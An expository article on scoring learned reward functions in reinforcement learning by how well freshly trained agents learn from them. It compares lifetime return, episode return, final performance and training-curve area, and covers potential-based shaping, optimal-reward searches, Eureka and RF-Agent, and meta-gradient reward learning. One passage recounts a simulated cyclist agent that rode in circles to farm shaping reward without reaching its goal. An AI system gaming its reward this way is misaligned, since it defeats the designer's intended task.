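# Evaluating learned reward functions by how well agents learn from them

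## What a learned reward is and how it can be scored

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Usually a person writes the reward function and then leaves it unchanged, but a computer can also produce one, for example by searching through thousands of candidates or by fitting a function to human judgements. Inspecting the resulting function reveals little about how good it is, because a reward influences behaviour only through what an agent learns from it. The direct test is to let agents learn from the reward and measure how well they do the task its designer had in mind. This test has several versions, and two of them can rank the same pair of rewards in opposite orders.

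### Agents, episodes and returns

At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new observation. For example, in a small grid world, the agent may have to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting square until the agent reaches the goal or the time limit. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions. In most current work, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters.

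The *return* is the sum of the rewards over some stretch of time. Most algorithms discount it by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching the goal sooner.

*Training* consists of many episodes, during which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to make actions with high returns more likely. Q-learning, an older and simpler method, instead keeps a running estimate (the Q-value) of the return that will follow each action in each state, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy.

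### The task reward and the learned reward

An untrained agent in the grid world above almost never reaches the goal, so it gets a long run of zeros and learns nothing from them. A designer might therefore add a small reward for picking up the key. The original reward, called the *task reward*, specifies what the designer wants. The added reward is there to help the agent learn, and it is called a *learned reward* if training or search produced it rather than a person. The literature has many names for this pair. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) calls them extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, while *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) puts the designer's goal into a "fitness function" and searches for a reward that serves it.

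Some researchers add the learned reward to the task reward, as Metoyer (2026) does in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. Others, such as Zheng and colleagues, train the agent on the learned reward alone. Either way, only the task reward should decide the score. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cites a classic warning from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, which let it collect the reward repeatedly and score highly on it without reaching the goal.

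Learned rewards come from three main sources:

- **Search and meta-learning.** A search tries many candidate rewards and keeps whichever one trains the best agents. Metoyer's search covers twelve numbers, which determine how much an agent gains from seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping it or toggling a door. In a reward-design experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), an AI agent writes the reward as code for a four-legged robot; a fixed program then trains a fresh policy on that code and scores the policy by a separate fitness measure. Meta-learning replaces trial and error over rewards with calculus. Zheng and colleagues follow the *meta-gradient*, which tells them how a small change in the reward would alter the agent's updates and, through those, the task reward it goes on to collect.
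- **Human preferences.** People compare pairs of behaviours, and a model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Language-model developers call the result a *reward model*, and often check it by its ranking accuracy, the share of output comparisons that it orders as the reference labels do.
- **Demonstrations.** An algorithm looks for a reward under which an expert's recorded behaviour would be the best available.

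### Four scores

Suppose an agent has trained on some learned reward, and write r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the *task* rewards it received, one per step. Zheng and colleagues define the return over one episode of T_ep steps as

$$G^{\text{ep}} = r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T_{\text{ep}}-1}\, r_{T_{\text{ep}}}.$$

This *episode return* measures the policy as it stood during that episode. An agent's *lifetime* is everything from its initialisation to the end of training, usually many episodes. With T steps in the lifetime, the *lifetime return* is

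$$G^{\text{life}} = r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\, r_T.$$

The formula is the same except for where the sum stops, but the lifetime return includes the early steps when the agent still acts poorly, so slow learning lowers the score. The discount factor in a score can differ from the one the agent learns with. Singh and colleagues use γ = 0.99 inside one of their agents but don't discount the fitness, which is the amount of food the agent eats in its life.

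*Final performance* ignores the fumbling. It is the task reward or success rate of the policy at the end of training. If a training log holds n success rates s₁, …, sₙ, one can average the last k of them:

$$P_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n} s_i.$$

The *training-curve area* averages the whole log instead:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

Metoyer computes both from the same runs. Each log has 98 entries, and each entry is the agent's success rate over its last 100 completed episodes, with a zero for any missing early value. The area is the mean of all 98. A run counts as having solved the task if the last nine entries average at least 0.9. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), the study that preceded Metoyer's search, has the same two measures. If the measurements fall at uneven intervals, a plain mean gives too much weight to crowded stretches. *eRLT* (2026), a study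 of robot learning, deals with this by joining neighbouring points with straight lines and dividing the area underneath by the length of training:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{(e_2-e_1)\,\tfrac{1}{2}(s_1+s_2) + \dots + (e_n-e_{n-1})\,\tfrac{1}{2}(s_{n-1}+s_n)}{e_n-e_1},$$

where sᵢ is the success rate at training epoch eᵢ. *AltNet* (2025) applies the same rule to returns, which makes the area an average return over the training run.

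Area and lifetime return are closely related but not the same. If two agents reach the goal on every attempt, one in 20 steps and the other in 100, both have an area of 1. Over a fixed number of steps, though, the faster agent completes five times as many episodes, so its undiscounted lifetime return is five times as large.

### Potential-based shaping, or why the optimal policy is not enough

Knowing that the best policy under a learned reward is also the best policy for the task leaves open most of the question of how well agents learn from that reward, so this check can't replace training runs. Potential-based shaping is the standard example, because it provably preserves the best policy.

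Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add to its reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of T steps, each intermediate potential enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

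If the potential is zero in every state where an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy. Suppose an agent starts four squares from the goal in a corridor, with no discounting and a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. Each step forward adds 1 to its total bonus, and each step back subtracts 1. However much the agent paces back and forth, the total is 4 when it reaches the goal, the same as on the shortest route, so it gains nothing extra from detours like the cyclist's circling.

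Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a term preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other added transition reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment. An optimal expert would behave identically under a reward and its shaped version, so it is impossible to tell from the expert's demonstrations which of the two they were following. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) analyzes ambiguities of this kind in detail.

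Shaping can change how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learner with the shaping term makes the same updates as one without it whose initial Q-values include the potential. A good potential therefore speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down, but either effect fades with enough experience.

Agents can learn at very different speeds from rewards that have the same optimal policy. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) reports an experiment with about ten million random reward functions for one small problem. For about 5,000 of them (0.05%), the optimal policy was the intended one. The researchers ran Q-learning on each of these for 10,000 steps and counted the steps at which the learner's preferred action matched the intended policy. The counts differed widely, even though all 5,000 rewards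 would have passed a check of the optimal policy.

It would also reject some rewards that work. Singh and colleagues point out that preserving the optimal policy is of limited use to an agent that will never reach that policy because its life is too short or it can't observe what it needs to. For such an agent, a good reward may have to change which policy is best, and keep changing it for the agent's whole life, to make up for the limitation. They add that fitness over a lifetime usually depends more on how efficiently the agent learns than on the policy it would eventually learn.

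### Two rewards and a reversal

In an invented example without discounting, an agent that learns from reward A collects 0.1 units of task reward per episode for its first 80 episodes and 0.9 per episode afterwards. An agent that learns from reward B also starts at 0.1 but rises to 0.7 after only 20 episodes and stays there.

Once both agents have settled, A has the better final performance, 0.9 against 0.7, and nothing about the length of training changes that. The lifetime return is another matter:

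| Lifetime in episodes | Total under A | Total under B | Average under A | Average under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 58 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 260 | 170 | 170 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 836 | 688 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

Between episodes 21 and 80, B gains 0.6 per episode on A and builds a lead of 36. From episode 81 on, A gains 0.2 per episode on B, so it needs another 180 episodes to catch up, and the ranking flips at episode 260. The ranking by average flips at the same point. If the per-episode figures are success rates, these averages correspond to the area under the training curve.

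Taylor and Stone (2009) note in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* that, given enough training, a slow learner with a slightly higher plateau will always overtake a fast one in total reward. They recommend total reward mainly for tasks with a well-defined duration. They also criticize final performance because it is often hard to tell whether a learner has finished improving. In the example, B would look better by final performance too if training stopped at episode 80.

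So we can't say which reward has the higher lifetime return until we fix the length of the lifetime. That length is part of the measure, as is any discount applied across episodes. If each episode counted for 1% less than the one before, A would never catch up with B, however long the agents lived.

### Giving the reward the credit

When a reward and an agent develop together over a long run, the agent may perform well because of the current reward or because of what it learned earlier, possibly from previous versions of the reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes how this can make the agent's performance a misleading measure of the reward in preference learning, where one agent trains on the reward while its behaviour supplies the examples that people compare. Even if that agent does well, a newly initialised agent may fail when it trains on the same reward.

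The remedy is *reinitialisation*: start a new agent from fresh parameters, so that only the reward carries over. Zheng and colleagues do this at the start of every lifetime, and Singh and colleagues reset the agent's Q-values for every environment they sample. Since fresh parameters are random, a single run may simply be lucky, and researchers average over many. In symbols, the score of a reward r is

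$$S(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,E}\big[M(h)\big],$$

where θ₀ stands for the new agent's initial parameters, E for a task from some chosen collection, h for the history of that agent as it trains on r, and M for whichever of the four measures one prefers. (When M is fitness over the lifetime, the reward with the highest such average is what Singh and colleagues call the optimal reward.)

Reinitialisation removes the old agent's influence from the result, but the history h still depends on the learning algorithm and its settings as well as the reward. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues therefore tried each candidate reward with a range of learning rates and exploration rates and kept its best result. The learner's starting policy also matters. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learners learned faster from rewards that adapted to their current policy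 than from rewards that didn't, and the advantage was larger when the learners began with different policies.

The choice of tasks affects the score through E. A reward for picking up keys, for example, will look much better if many of the tasks have locked doors. The training budget affects the score through the length of h. Metoyer first compared two baseline agents over one million steps, one with only the task reward and one with a standard bonus for novel views. Their results were indistinguishable on every candidate training task, and Metoyer then set the budget for scoring candidate rewards at two million steps.

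## Searching through thousands of candidate rewards

The most direct way to find a good reward is to list many candidates, run agents for whole lifetimes under each one, and keep the reward whose agents did best. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ran such searches in two small grid worlds. A year later, Singh and colleagues reported one of these searches in more detail and added a third experiment. They were inspired by evolution, which presumably shaped what animals find rewarding according to how well those animals reproduced.

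### The optimal reward problem

The optimal reward is the one with the highest expected fitness over a lifetime. For a learning agent A, a set 𝓡 of rewards that it could use, environments E with probabilities P(E), and the fitness F(h) of a complete life history h, it is

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big],$$

where ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for agent A learning from reward r in environment E. The inner average covers luck within a lifetime, such as random exploratory moves, and the outer one covers differences between environments.

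The set 𝓡 must include a *fitness-based* reward, which directly rewards the agent for whatever raises its fitness. The optimal reward therefore always does at least as well as the fitness-based one, but whether it does better is an open question.

To estimate the score of one candidate, Singh and colleagues ran this loop with a Q-learning agent:

1. Fix a learning rate α, which sets how far each new experience moves a Q-value, and an exploration rate ε, the share of steps on which the agent acts at random.
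2. Draw an environment at random.
3. Reset the agent's Q-values to random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001.
4. Let the agent live one full lifetime, learning only from the candidate reward.
5. Compute the fitness of that lifetime.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N environments and average the results.
7. Do all of this again for other values of α and ε on a coarse grid, and keep the highest average.

In symbols, the estimate is

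$$\hat S(r) = \max_{\alpha,\varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(h_i).$$

Because of step 7, the score measures the reward together with the settings that work best for it, so someone who uses different settings may not get the same result.

### Food, water and boxes

The Hungry-Thirsty world is a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One random corner has food and another has water, and both stay there for the agent's whole life of 75,000 steps. Each meal relieves hunger for one step and adds 1 to the agent's fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. An agent that never leaves the food therefore soon becomes too thirsty to eat.

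The candidate rewards depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. That makes four numbers between −1 and 1, and the researchers tried 3,240 combinations. This one won:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalized hungry agents more if they were also thirsty. Fitness depended heavily on the size of this extra penalty and was highest when it was 0.04 per step. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents didn't eat often enough.

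This would be hard to guess from the table. Singh and colleagues ignored the not-hungry states when they calculated the penalty, because agents spend so little time in them. The calculation therefore leaves out the 1.0 in the bottom row, which looks like a bonus for being thirsty.

The reward can encode that water is worth having, because that is true in every environment. It can't encode where the water is, since the location changes from one environment to the next. Each agent then learned its own route and ended up walking back and forth between food and water.

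The Boxes world uses the same grid, with a box in each of two random corners. A closed box normally holds food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, the only time the agent can eat. Then it opens fully and the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards that depended on hunger and the state of the boxes, and averaged the results for each over 200 sampled environments.

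The search ran under two conditions. In the first, agents lived for 10,000 steps and there was food throughout. In the second, they lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes held no food for the first 10,000, so no agent could earn fitness during that time.

The best reward for the second condition gives 0.5 after a meal if both boxes are open and 0.3 if only one is. A hungry agent gets −0.01 while a box is half-open and −0.05 the rest of the time, so opening a box raises its reward by 0.04 even if the box is empty. Agents with this reward spent the foodless half of their lives opening boxes. When food appeared, they collected it at a nearly constant rate from the start.

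The best fitness-based reward in this condition gave 0.5 after a meal and −0.01 otherwise. Agents with this reward began to learn that boxes lead to food only once the food was there. They also settled into a worse routine, mostly waiting beside one box until it closed, while agents with the best reward ran between the two. An open box takes ten steps on average to close and the average walk between boxes is shorter than that, so running is better than waiting. A score taken only at the end of life would reflect the better routine but not the head start in learning.

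### Foraging for a hidden worm

The third experiment uses a different kind of agent, and the effect is much larger. Three dead-end corridors form a 3 × 3 grid, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can see a worm only when standing on the same square.

This agent builds a model of the world by counting what has followed each action in each situation, rather than using Q-learning. At every step, it computes the best plan under that model. The model treats the agent's current observation as the full state of the world, which is wrong here because the places the agent has recently checked also carry information about where the worm is.

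The candidate rewards had two parts:

$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,\varphi_F(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right).$$

Here φ_F is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c(s, a) is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. The bracket equals 0.5 for an action it took two steps ago and 0.99 for one it took 100 steps ago. A positive β_c therefore pays the agent for doing what it hasn't done lately. Multiplying both coefficients by the same positive number leaves the plans unchanged, so the search only had to cover a circle of directions. Singh and colleagues report these averages over 200 sampled environments:

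| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Zero reward (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |

An agent rewarded only for worms gets about one per lifetime, far fewer than it would find by wandering at random. It gets stuck because its model keeps predicting food where it found food before. With the best reward, the model makes the same false predictions, but the reward for neglected actions keeps the agent moving through all three corridors.

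### Why a different reward can win

If an agent always found the behaviour with the highest return, rewarding it for food would be enough to make it eat as much as possible. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued more generally that a reward that differs from the designer's goal helps because practical agents are limited, and that which reward helps depends on the limitation.

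In Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes, agents are limited mainly by time. Singh and colleagues note that their agents in Boxes generally die before converging on an optimal policy. A reward for opening boxes spares each new agent the time needed to discover a fact that was also true in every earlier environment.

In Foraging, what the agent lacks is information. Sorg and colleagues ran that world for 200,000 steps and added an agent that remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal and plans accordingly. This agent ate 0.115 worms per step. The forgetful agent with the best reward managed 0.075, and the random agent 0.006, so the reward makes up for much of the missing memory but not all of it. (In the shorter experiment, the same best reward had earned only about 0.041 per step. A slow start probably explains the difference, since it weighs more in a life of 10,000 steps.)

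To test weak planning, the same researchers made the worm visible and varied how many steps ahead the agent could look, searching for the best reward separately at each depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0, the agent acts at random whatever its reward. Planning all the way to a worm takes at most 8 steps, and from that depth on the task reward was already optimal. At the depths in between, an agent with the best reward sometimes matched or beat an agent that used the task reward and looked two steps further ahead. I find this the most convincing of the experiments because it changes only the agent's limitation.

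### Could shaping do the same?

Singh and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping can't produce the benefit they found, because its effect on the Q-values fades and because preserving the optimal policy does little to help an agent that never reaches it. The argument holds for the agent that can't see the worm, but it is too strong for agents that have short lifetimes or plan only a few steps ahead.

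In the Foraging experiment, shaping would not change the agent's behaviour, so the agent would still eat about one worm. The agent solves its own model completely at every step, and Ng, Harada and Russell's proof applies to any model, including a false one. For any potential Φ defined on what the agent observes, shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of actions stays the same.

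Short lives are a different matter, because an effect that wears off slowly can last a lifetime. In fact, some of the benefit in the grid-world experiments already comes from shaping. Take a potential with the same value k in every state. The shaping term is then

$$F = \gamma k - k = -(1-\gamma)\,k,$$

which at γ = 0.99 and k = 1 is −0.01 on every step. The best fitness-based reward in the second Boxes condition, 0.5 after a meal and −0.01 otherwise, is therefore the same as paying 0.51 for meals and nothing else, plus a shaping term. Its effect is to raise all the initial Q-values by 1. Untried actions then look better than tried ones, and the agent explores.

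Rewards that are positive for eating and exactly 0 otherwise can't produce this optimism, and Singh and colleagues suspected that this was why they did very poorly in Hungry-Thirsty. Rewarding open boxes or penalising thirst brought gains beyond those from optimism. The researchers didn't test potentials that depend on boxes or thirst, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of that further gain shaping could have produced. They argue that during the half of the agent's life without food, a shaping bonus would help only if it lasted until the food arrived. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how long a bonus would last.

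Shaping can also help an agent that plans only d steps ahead. Over those d steps the potentials cancel as usual and leave

$$\gamma^d\,\Phi(s_d) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The second term is the same for every plan, but the first depends on where the plan ends. The agent now prefers plans that end in states with high potential, much as a chess program scores the positions at the end of its search. If the potential equaled each state's true long-run value, the agent would only need to look one step ahead.

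Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, studied such end-of-plan scores. They showed that for many planning agents, any such score can be replaced by a reward that produces equivalent behaviour, but some rewards have no equivalent score. The wider choice of behaviours available through rewards improved performance when the agent made other approximations besides looking only a few steps ahead.

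### Rewards written as code

Trying every combination is feasible only when the reward has a few numbers to set. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) uses genetic programming to search instead, and *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) adjusts the reward by following a gradient during the agent's life. More recently, researchers have used language models to write the candidates as code.

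The best-known early example is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). *Eureka* gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the code that defines what the robot observes, and asked for 16 reward functions. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained a policy on each one whose code ran. GPT-4 then received the best reward, with a text summary of how its components and the task score had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. Each search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for up to 400 candidates.

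Ma and colleagues credit their problem definition to Singh and his co-authors, but they changed what the score applies to. In Ma and colleagues' version, the learning algorithm turns a reward R into a policy π, and the fitness function takes only that policy:

$$\text{find } R \text{ that maximizes } F(\pi), \quad \pi = \mathcal{A}(R).$$

The history of learning has dropped out. During the search, each candidate gets one training run and a task score for the resulting policy. The final reward gets five fresh runs. In each of them the researchers save the policy at ten evenly spaced checkpoints and keep the best score, so the published figure is

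$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\;\max_{1\le k\le 10} F(\pi_{j,k}),$$

where π_{j,k} is the policy at checkpoint k of run j. The task score F itself varies. For a running robot it is forward speed, for a quadcopter it is minus the distance to the target, and for most two-handed tasks it is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Under this formula, a policy scores the same whether it reaches 90% success at the second checkpoint, at the tenth, or halfway through before collapsing. Lifetime fitness would give all three different scores. Speed still matters a little, since a reward that needs more training than the fixed budget allows will score badly. Ma and colleagues did plot training curves for the two-handed tasks, where agents learned faster on average from Eureka's rewards than from human-written ones, but the search didn't select for that.

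Eureka's rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 tasks. A few of the rewards that did better were negatively correlated with the human reward for the same task, so a check for similarity to expert rewards would have rejected them.

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept this way of scoring but changed the search. Eureka carries only the best reward forward from each round, whereas RF-Agent stores every candidate in a tree, with its code, task score and training summary. When choosing which branch to extend, it favours branches that have scored well and those it has explored little. It also considers the language model's estimate of how well a reward will work, but gives this less weight as the search goes on. The language model can then modify a reward, combine it with other high-scoring ones, or try something quite different.

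Each candidate trains a policy for a fixed number of steps and receives the task score F. For the final comparison, Gao and colleagues trained on five random seeds that the search hadn't used and averaged the best checkpoint scores. The designs compare as follows:

| | Candidates | Test of each candidate | Score that picks the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (Singh and colleagues) | 54,000 | 200 lifetimes per learning setting | Food eaten over the whole lifetime |
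| Eureka (Ma and colleagues) | Up to 400 per task | One training run | Task score of the trained policy |
| RF-Agent (Gao and colleagues) | 80 or 512 per task | Training for a fixed number of steps | Task score of the trained policy |

On seven simulated robot tasks, with GPT-4o writing the rewards, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00, on a scale where 0 is training on the task score alone and 1 is training on the human-written reward. Most of that gap comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The success rate there is 0.04 with the task score and 0.11 with the human reward, and because the scale divides by that small difference, RF-Agent's success rate of 0.79 becomes a normalized score of about 10.7. Without the cabinet task, RF-Agent's lead shrinks to roughly 1.34 against 1.19. Ma and colleagues had already dealt with the same problem by capping each task's score at 3 before averaging.

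### Cost, search space and the choice of agent

All of these searches take a lot of computation. In Boxes, testing 54,000 rewards in 200 environments for 10,000 steps each takes 108 billion steps for each pair of learning and exploration rates, although a step in a small grid takes little computation. RF-Agent's two-handed tasks need 100 million steps per candidate, or about 51 billion for 512 candidates, and took 40 hours per task on four graphics cards. The language model is a minor expense by comparison, with calls costing 32 cents on one of the simpler tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reduce the number of training runs.

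The compute needed to train agents also limits how carefully each candidate can be tested. With only one run per candidate, a mediocre reward can win by luck, which makes the winner's search score too high. Retraining with the winning reward five times gives a fairer estimate of its performance, but doesn't recover a better reward that was rejected after an unlucky run.

The early searches also covered only what their designers had thought to include. Singh and colleagues chose the values for Boxes after experimenting with that world, and set the closing probability so that running between boxes would be worthwhile. In Foraging, they included a measure of how recently the agent had tried each action because they expected systematic exploration to help, and the search then determined how much weight to give it. Writing rewards as code removes the fixed template, but a few hundred programs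 are a tiny sample of those a language model could write.

Finally, the search picks the best reward for one particular learner. The small penalties in Hungry-Thirsty encourage exploration because the agent's Q-values start near 0. A hungry, thirsty agent that loses 0.05 every step forever has a discounted return of −5, so an untried action valued at 0 looks attractive. If the Q-values started at −10, the same penalties would make untried actions look worse than familiar ones. Eureka also depends on its learner. Ma and colleagues used PPO settings that others had tuned for the human-written rewards, and they suspect that this is why training on Eureka's rewards progressed less smoothly.

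## Rewards trained for lifetime return or for episode return

A search can cover a reward with four adjustable numbers, but Zheng and colleagues' reward was a neural network with thousands, so they adjusted it by following the meta-gradient. They trained it for lifetime return, the same target as in Singh and colleagues' searches. For comparison, they also trained rewards for episode return, and agents learned less well from those in three of the four test worlds.

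### One object per episode

One of the four worlds, Random ABC, is simple enough to work out by hand. It is a 5 × 5 room with three objects, A, B and C, and an episode ends as soon as the agent reaches one of them. Each object's reward is drawn uniformly at random at the start of a lifetime and stays the same for all 50 episodes. The reward ranges from −1 to 1 for A, −0.5 to 0 for B, and 0 to 0.5 for C.

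B is never worth having. C is safe and pays 0.25 on average. A pays 0 on average but might pay as much as 1, and the only way to find out is to go there. Suppose an agent tries A once and C once and then keeps whichever paid more. If C pays c, the better of the two is worth on average

$$\int_{-1}^{c}\frac{c}{2}\,da+\int_{c}^{1}\frac{a}{2}\,da=\frac{(1+c)^2}{4}.$$

Averaging this over all values of c from 0 to 0.5 gives 19/48, or about 0.396. The table compares this plan with going to C every time:

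| Episodes in the lifetime | Total from always taking C | Total from trying A and C, then keeping the better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 50 | 12.50 | 19.25 |

Exploring pays from a lifetime of four episodes. (A slightly smarter agent tries A first and returns to it only if it paid more than 0.25, C's average. That agent is already ahead at three episodes, with 0.78 against 0.75.)

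Episode return counts the first trip to A as a loss of 0.25 compared with C, because what the agent learns there only raises its return in later episodes. A reward trained for episode return should therefore push new agents towards C. It can still send an agent back to A if the agent has wandered there by chance and found it valuable, but training for episode return does not favour rewards that make the agent explore A in the first place.

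### Following the gradient through the agent's updates

Write η for the parameters of the reward network and θ for those of the agent's policy. The quantity to maximize is

$$J(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0\sim\Theta,\;\mathcal{T}\sim p(\mathcal{T})}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\eta(\tau\mid\theta_0)}\big[G^{\text{life}}\big]\Big].$$

The outer average is over freshly initialized policies θ₀ and tasks 𝒯 drawn from a fixed distribution. In Random ABC, a task is one set of values for A, B and C. The inner average is over the lifetimes τ that can result when an agent starting from θ₀ trains on the reward r_η. This objective is Singh and colleagues' optimal reward problem with lifetime return as the fitness.

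The agent never optimizes the lifetime return itself. It trains by *policy gradient*, a standard method that makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Here that return is the sum of *learned* rewards up to the end of the current episode:

$$\theta_k=\theta_{k-1}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[G^{\text{ep}}_{\eta,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big]_{\theta=\theta_{k-1}},\qquad G^{\text{ep}}_{\eta,t}=\sum_{i=t}^{T_{\text{ep}}-1}\bar\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_\eta(\tau_{i+1}).$$

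Here π_θ(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, α is the learning rate, and γ̄ = 0.9 is the agent's own discount factor. So the agent is an ordinary learner that counts rewards only up to the end of the episode, and any incentive to act for the benefit of later episodes has to come from the reward.

The reward parameters η appear inside this update, and the update is an ordinary differentiable formula. It is therefore possible to calculate ∇_ηθ_t, which describes how the policy parameters at time t would have differed under a slightly different reward. The chain rule then gives the meta-gradient:

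$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta)=\mathbb{E}\big[G_t^{\text{life}}\;\nabla_{\theta_t}\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t\mid s_t)\;\nabla_\eta\theta_t\big].$$

From right to left, the factors measure how the learned reward changed the policy, how that change affected the probability of the action the agent took, and how much task reward the agent received from then until the end of its life. If the agent received a lot, the update changes the learned reward to make such actions more likely.

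A stripped-down version of Random ABC shows how much depends on the last of these. Suppose an agent already knows that C pays 0.25 and has ten episodes left. Its policy has one parameter, θ, and picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and C otherwise. The learned reward is η for reaching A and 0 for reaching C. Start with θ = η = 0, so that the agent picks each object half the time. One average policy update then moves θ to αη/4, and the meta-gradient at that point is

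$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta}=\frac{\alpha}{16}\,(G_A-G_C),$$

where G_A and G_C are the average returns after picking A or C. For episode return the bracket is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so the update lowers the reward for reaching A. For undiscounted lifetime return, a visit to A followed by nine episodes with the better object is worth 3.52, and ten visits to C are worth 2.5. The bracket is now about +1.02, and the same formula raises the reward for A.

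### Five updates and an estimate of the rest

Calculating the exact meta-gradient requires tracing the effect of η through every policy update in a lifetime. There can be thousands of updates, so Zheng and colleagues stop after N = 5. In Random ABC the agent updates its policy every four steps, so five updates cover 20 steps, often only a few episodes.

To make up for this, they train a second network, the *lifetime value function* V_φ, to predict how much task reward the agent will collect in the rest of its life. The meta-gradient then uses n steps of real task reward and the prediction for everything after that:

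$$G_t^{\text{life},\phi}=r_{t+1}+\gamma\,r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}\,r_{t+n}+\gamma^n\,V_\phi(\tau_{t+n}).$$

Training nudges the prediction towards this partly observed total:

$$\phi'=\phi+\alpha'\big(G_t^{\text{life},\phi}-V_\phi(\tau_t)\big)\nabla_\phi V_\phi(\tau_t).$$

In Random ABC, an agent that has just discovered that A gives a reward of 0.8 can expect more reward in later episodes than one that has only visited C. Once V_φ reflects this, the reward network gets credit for the discovery before those episodes happen. Zheng and colleagues found these estimates crucial for assigning credit across episodes. However, the learned reward can account for later episodes only as well as V_φ predicts their rewards.

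The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a task and a freshly initialized policy.
2. Let the agent act for a few steps and update its policy on the learned reward. Do this five times.
3. Update the reward network with the meta-gradient, and V_φ with the rule above.
4. Continue from the agent's current policy, repeating steps 2 and 3 until its lifetime ends.
5. Start again with a new task and a new policy.

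Training runs 64 such lifetimes in parallel and updates the reward network 200,000 times. For Random ABC, this takes about 256 million steps of experience, although a single lifetime lasts at most 500 steps. The researchers tested the finished reward by training new agents on it.

### Why the reward network needs the whole history

A fixed reward for reaching A can't be right in every Random ABC lifetime, because A is the best object in some lifetimes and the worst in others. The agent's best next action depends on what it has already tried and how much reward that gave. The agent can't keep track of this itself, because its policy depends only on the current state, and earlier episodes affect it only through slow changes to its parameters.

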